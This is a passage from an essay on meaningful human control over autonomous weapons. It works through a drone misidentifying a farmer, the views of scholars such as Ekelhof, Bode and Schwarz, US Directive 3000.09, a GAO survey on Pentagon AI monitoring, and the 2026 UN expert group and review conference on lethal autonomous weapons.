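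The operator is also part of the system. With a second camera and a minute to look, she might correct most of the software's errors, and the system as a whole could track well even with software that tracks badly. In the actual case, she had only the same infrared picture as the software.

Tracking failed in another way after the link dropped. The guidance software followed the marked figure, but it would have done the same if he had turned out to be a gunman and raised his hands to surrender. It responded to his location, not to the reason for attacking him. Similarly, a servant who keeps carrying out an order after the reason for it has gone is obeying his employer without responding to his employer's reasons.

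Tracing depends on who knew what. The operator knew the field but perhaps not the error rate. The developer may have known the error rate but not that the army would fly the drone over farms. If each had only half the necessary understanding, neither clearly satisfies the condition. The commander might, because she knew where the drone was going and could have asked for the test results. The phrase "in a position to understand" covers a commander who negligently never asked, which is sensible because the family could fairly blame her.

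One difficulty is that a system can serve several people whose reasons conflict. The operator may want to be sure of each target, while her commander wants more strikes before dark. A system that approves doubtful targets tracks the commander's reasons and not the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to *relevant moral* reasons, which presumably rules out a wish for a high strike count. But someone has to decide which reasons are relevant, and armies and their critics will disagree.

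The account also sets no pass mark for the measurements it proposes, so it leaves open whether mislabelling five shovels in 100 is good enough. Even so, it shows that people can still demand human control when humans and machines share control. Mixed perception is harder to accommodate, because people cannot respond to a fact that never reaches any of them, however they are organised.

### Control spread over many people

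Tracing requires one person with enough understanding, but armies seldom give one person all the relevant knowledge. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people in the debate wrongly picture a single operator with a single weapon. In a planned air strike, intelligence staff propose the target, lawyers and commanders review it, and planners choose the bomb. The pilot then releases it at coordinates that other people worked out, sometimes through cloud, and may never see what she hits. On her own, she has little meaningful control, even if her bomb is not autonomous.

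Ekelhof argues that control was already spread over many people before anyone worried about autonomy, so a useful standard has to examine the whole targeting process. This is a good correction to scales such as Sharkey's levels, which describe one person's relation to one weapon. But a standard that covers the whole process is also easier to meet on paper, because an army could point to dozens of people who each checked something and call that control.

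The strike on the hospital in Kunduz shows how control spread over many people can fail. The people involved had all the information needed to prevent the attack before it began, but nobody at headquarters checked the coordinates against the list of protected sites. Spreading control works only if what one person knows reaches someone who can act on it in time. An army can test this in exercises by planting a protected site among the targets and seeing whether anyone stops the strike.

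### What existing weapons have made normal

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies how military practice creates norms, argues with her co-authors that states have already accepted very little human control without ever openly deciding to. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), she and Tom Watts examined air-defence systems, which armies have been automating for decades. They found that human operators were still present but had little to contribute to a particular decision to fire, because they often did not understand how the system produced its output, lacked a good picture of the surrounding situation, and had too little time to question the output.

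The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq fit this description. The crew that shot down the Tornado was hurried, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case misunderstood the system's settings.

Defenders of these systems could reply that air defence is a special case, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and the question of civilian status does not arise for a missile. Minimal control may be acceptable there even if it is not in a farmer's field. American policy reflects this view. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks and target objects rather than people.

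Bode worries that the low standard will spread. Once armies regard a hurried veto as human control when the target is a missile, they can cite it as a precedent for other targets. Horowitz and Scharre's approach shows how this could happen without bad faith. They wanted a definition to reflect how people control existing weapons, because a standard that hardly any weapon has ever met would be of little use. That is reasonable, but if automation has already reduced the operator's role in some of those weapons, a standard based on them would permit that reduced role.

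Existing weapons can still be useful evidence if one looks at their failures as well as their use. The record on Patriot, for example, includes criticism from within the military, because Army researchers judged its rate of attacks on friendly aircraft unacceptable. Bode's evidence shows that low control has become common in one kind of weapon, but not that states have agreed to it for attacks on people, and most of them are asking for the opposite.

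### Judgement that wears away

Suppose an army puts one well-informed person in charge, gives her time and lets her refuse. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that even this would be enough. In *Autonomous weapons systems, artificial intelligence, and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), she argues roughly as follows:

1. Meaningful control over killing requires moral judgement, and not just the authority to press a button.
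2. Weapons that rely on artificial intelligence present people as data to sort, at a speed and in quantities that suit the machine.
3. Someone who works inside such a system adapts to its pace and its categories.
4. So the system weakens the judgement that its human controller is supposed to supply.

Schwarz worries about an operator who asks only whether a man is armed and no longer asks anything else, such as whether he has to die. This differs from automation bias, in which the operator accepts a wrong answer about whether the man is armed.

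Experiments give Schwarz's claim only limited support. Belgian cadets and officers felt only slightly less responsible when they had AI advice, and West Point cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer. But those studies lasted minutes or hours, and the claim is about what happens over months or years. Testing it would require following the same operators through a long posting and comparing them with colleagues who did similar work without the software.

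If judgement does fade with disuse, practice might preserve it. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand for this reason. An army could rotate its reviewers, limit how many targets each sees in a day, and have them discuss difficult cases without software. Schwarz could answer that moral judgement differs from landing a plane because no instrument shows when someone has lost it. Practice with planted errors might also produce a reviewer who is excellent at noticing when software has mistaken a shovel for a rifle, but who never asks whether a man with a real rifle is a threat.

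Schwarz is right that spotting errors and judging whether to kill are different skills. But her argument does not establish that control is impossible, since people in other jobs that reduce human beings to files, including some judges and asylum officers, have kept their judgement. Whether they do often depends on workload. Her argument is therefore most persuasive against systems valued mainly for volume, because an army that slowed down to protect its reviewers' judgement would lose much of the benefit it bought the software for.

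### Control over going to war

Suchman argued in 2025 that human control has to cover the decision to go to war as well as the use of weapons. An operator with two cameras, an hour to think and a working communications link could satisfy every definition above in a war her government had no right to start. She would have real control over the strike, but the people she killed would still have died without good reason. Debates about what the operator sees on her screen can make such a war look well regulated.

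The law of war deliberately separates the question of whether a war is just from the question of how it is fought. It imposes the same duties on both sides, whoever started the fighting, because otherwise each army would claim that its just cause excused it from sparing civilians. If states had to agree on which wars are just before regulating weapons, they would never regulate them.

Suchman's argument withstands this reply if control over going to war is an addition to control over weapons, not a condition for it. The two are also connected in practice. Governments may find it easier to start a war when machines take the risks, and software that proposes thousands of targets may make a war look quick and manageable. Control over going to war belongs with parliaments, courts and cabinets. A weapons treaty has little effect on them, so an expert group on autonomous weapons could adopt every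 other proposal in the debate without advancing Suchman's demand.

### American policy

The American rules, in Directive 3000.09, require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and do not mention "meaningful human control". The American wording leaves more room to vary the requirement from weapon to weapon.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires annual reviews of it. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

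The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision may prioritize. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and its definition of controllability covers monitoring a system's operation and results, and correcting problems when necessary. It mentions human oversight only once, in a criticism of America's competitors for having little regard for it. The definition does not specify who must monitor the system or how soon problems must be corrected. After the link dropped, nobody could monitor or correct the drone that was about to kill the farmer. The wording seems to allow for corrective action as late as an engineer retraining the software a month afterward.

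Even the slower kind of monitoring may be patchy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach staff those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300.

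### The United Nations text

The states in the weapons convention worked through a group of governmental experts, which met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft called the "rolling text". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), kept the idea but put "judgement" before "control".

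The term "context-appropriate" postponed much of the disagreement. In 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for example before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by campaigners who follow the talks. If they can, a planner who confines a tank-hunting weapon to one map square for one hour at night can have control, which is Wood's view of weapons that extend a person's will. Otherwise, the weapon is unlawful however carefully the planner chose the square.

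The chair then moved human judgement and control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes. The move might suggest a new duty, but after the group adopted its final report, Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

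The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and some detail on how people exercise them. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of control, which would leave a common standard with little content.

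The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the elements are worth keeping but insufficient. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A ban on targeting people would avoid many recognition problems, because the weapon would not have to distinguish civilians from combatants.

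### The review conference

The review conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that before the conference, at least 50 states had called for a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The conference works by consensus, so a few opponents could block what most states wanted.

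The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, and in October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution that called for negotiations. But some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the states compromised and agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Within its two years, the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. A News quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

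If the consensus talks fail, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined that treaty, though it did reduce its landmine stocks over time. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still influence the states building the most advanced ones if they did not join, but it could not require them to show operators any information.

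### Who decides, and what she sees

Most of the wording in these texts concerns who decides, whether the operator, the commander or the chain of command, but some concerns what the person deciding understands. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the March session, welcomed a draft paragraph with measures to improve users' "functional understanding" of weapons. The chair's summary of the final report mentions a related requirement, that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

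An operator can understand a weapon without seeing its target clearly. The operator in the farmer example might have passed an exam on how the drone worked and still been unable to tell wood from metal on her screen. Knowing the error rate would have helped her more, and a broad reading of "functional understanding" would include that knowledge.

The American directive addresses the operator's screen more directly. It requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. This would cover the farmer's drone, but status means whether the system is working and what it is doing, and the drone was working perfectly. A screen could meet the requirement while labeling a man with a shovel as "armed".

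The international elements would probably not cover the drone, because they concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and this operator intervened when she marked him. The label that misled her came from a kind of software that the talks have largely left out of their definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The paper is concerned more with military strategy than with errors like this one, but if a revised American directive adopted the idea, labelling software might have to pass the tests required of weapons before it could be used.

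A short rule about what operators see could require each label to describe what the sensor detected, such as "long object" rather than "armed". It could also require the screen to show how often the label had been wrong in similar terrain, and forbid an attack on a person identified by only one kind of sensor. An inspector could check compliance with each requirement without settling what "meaningful" means.
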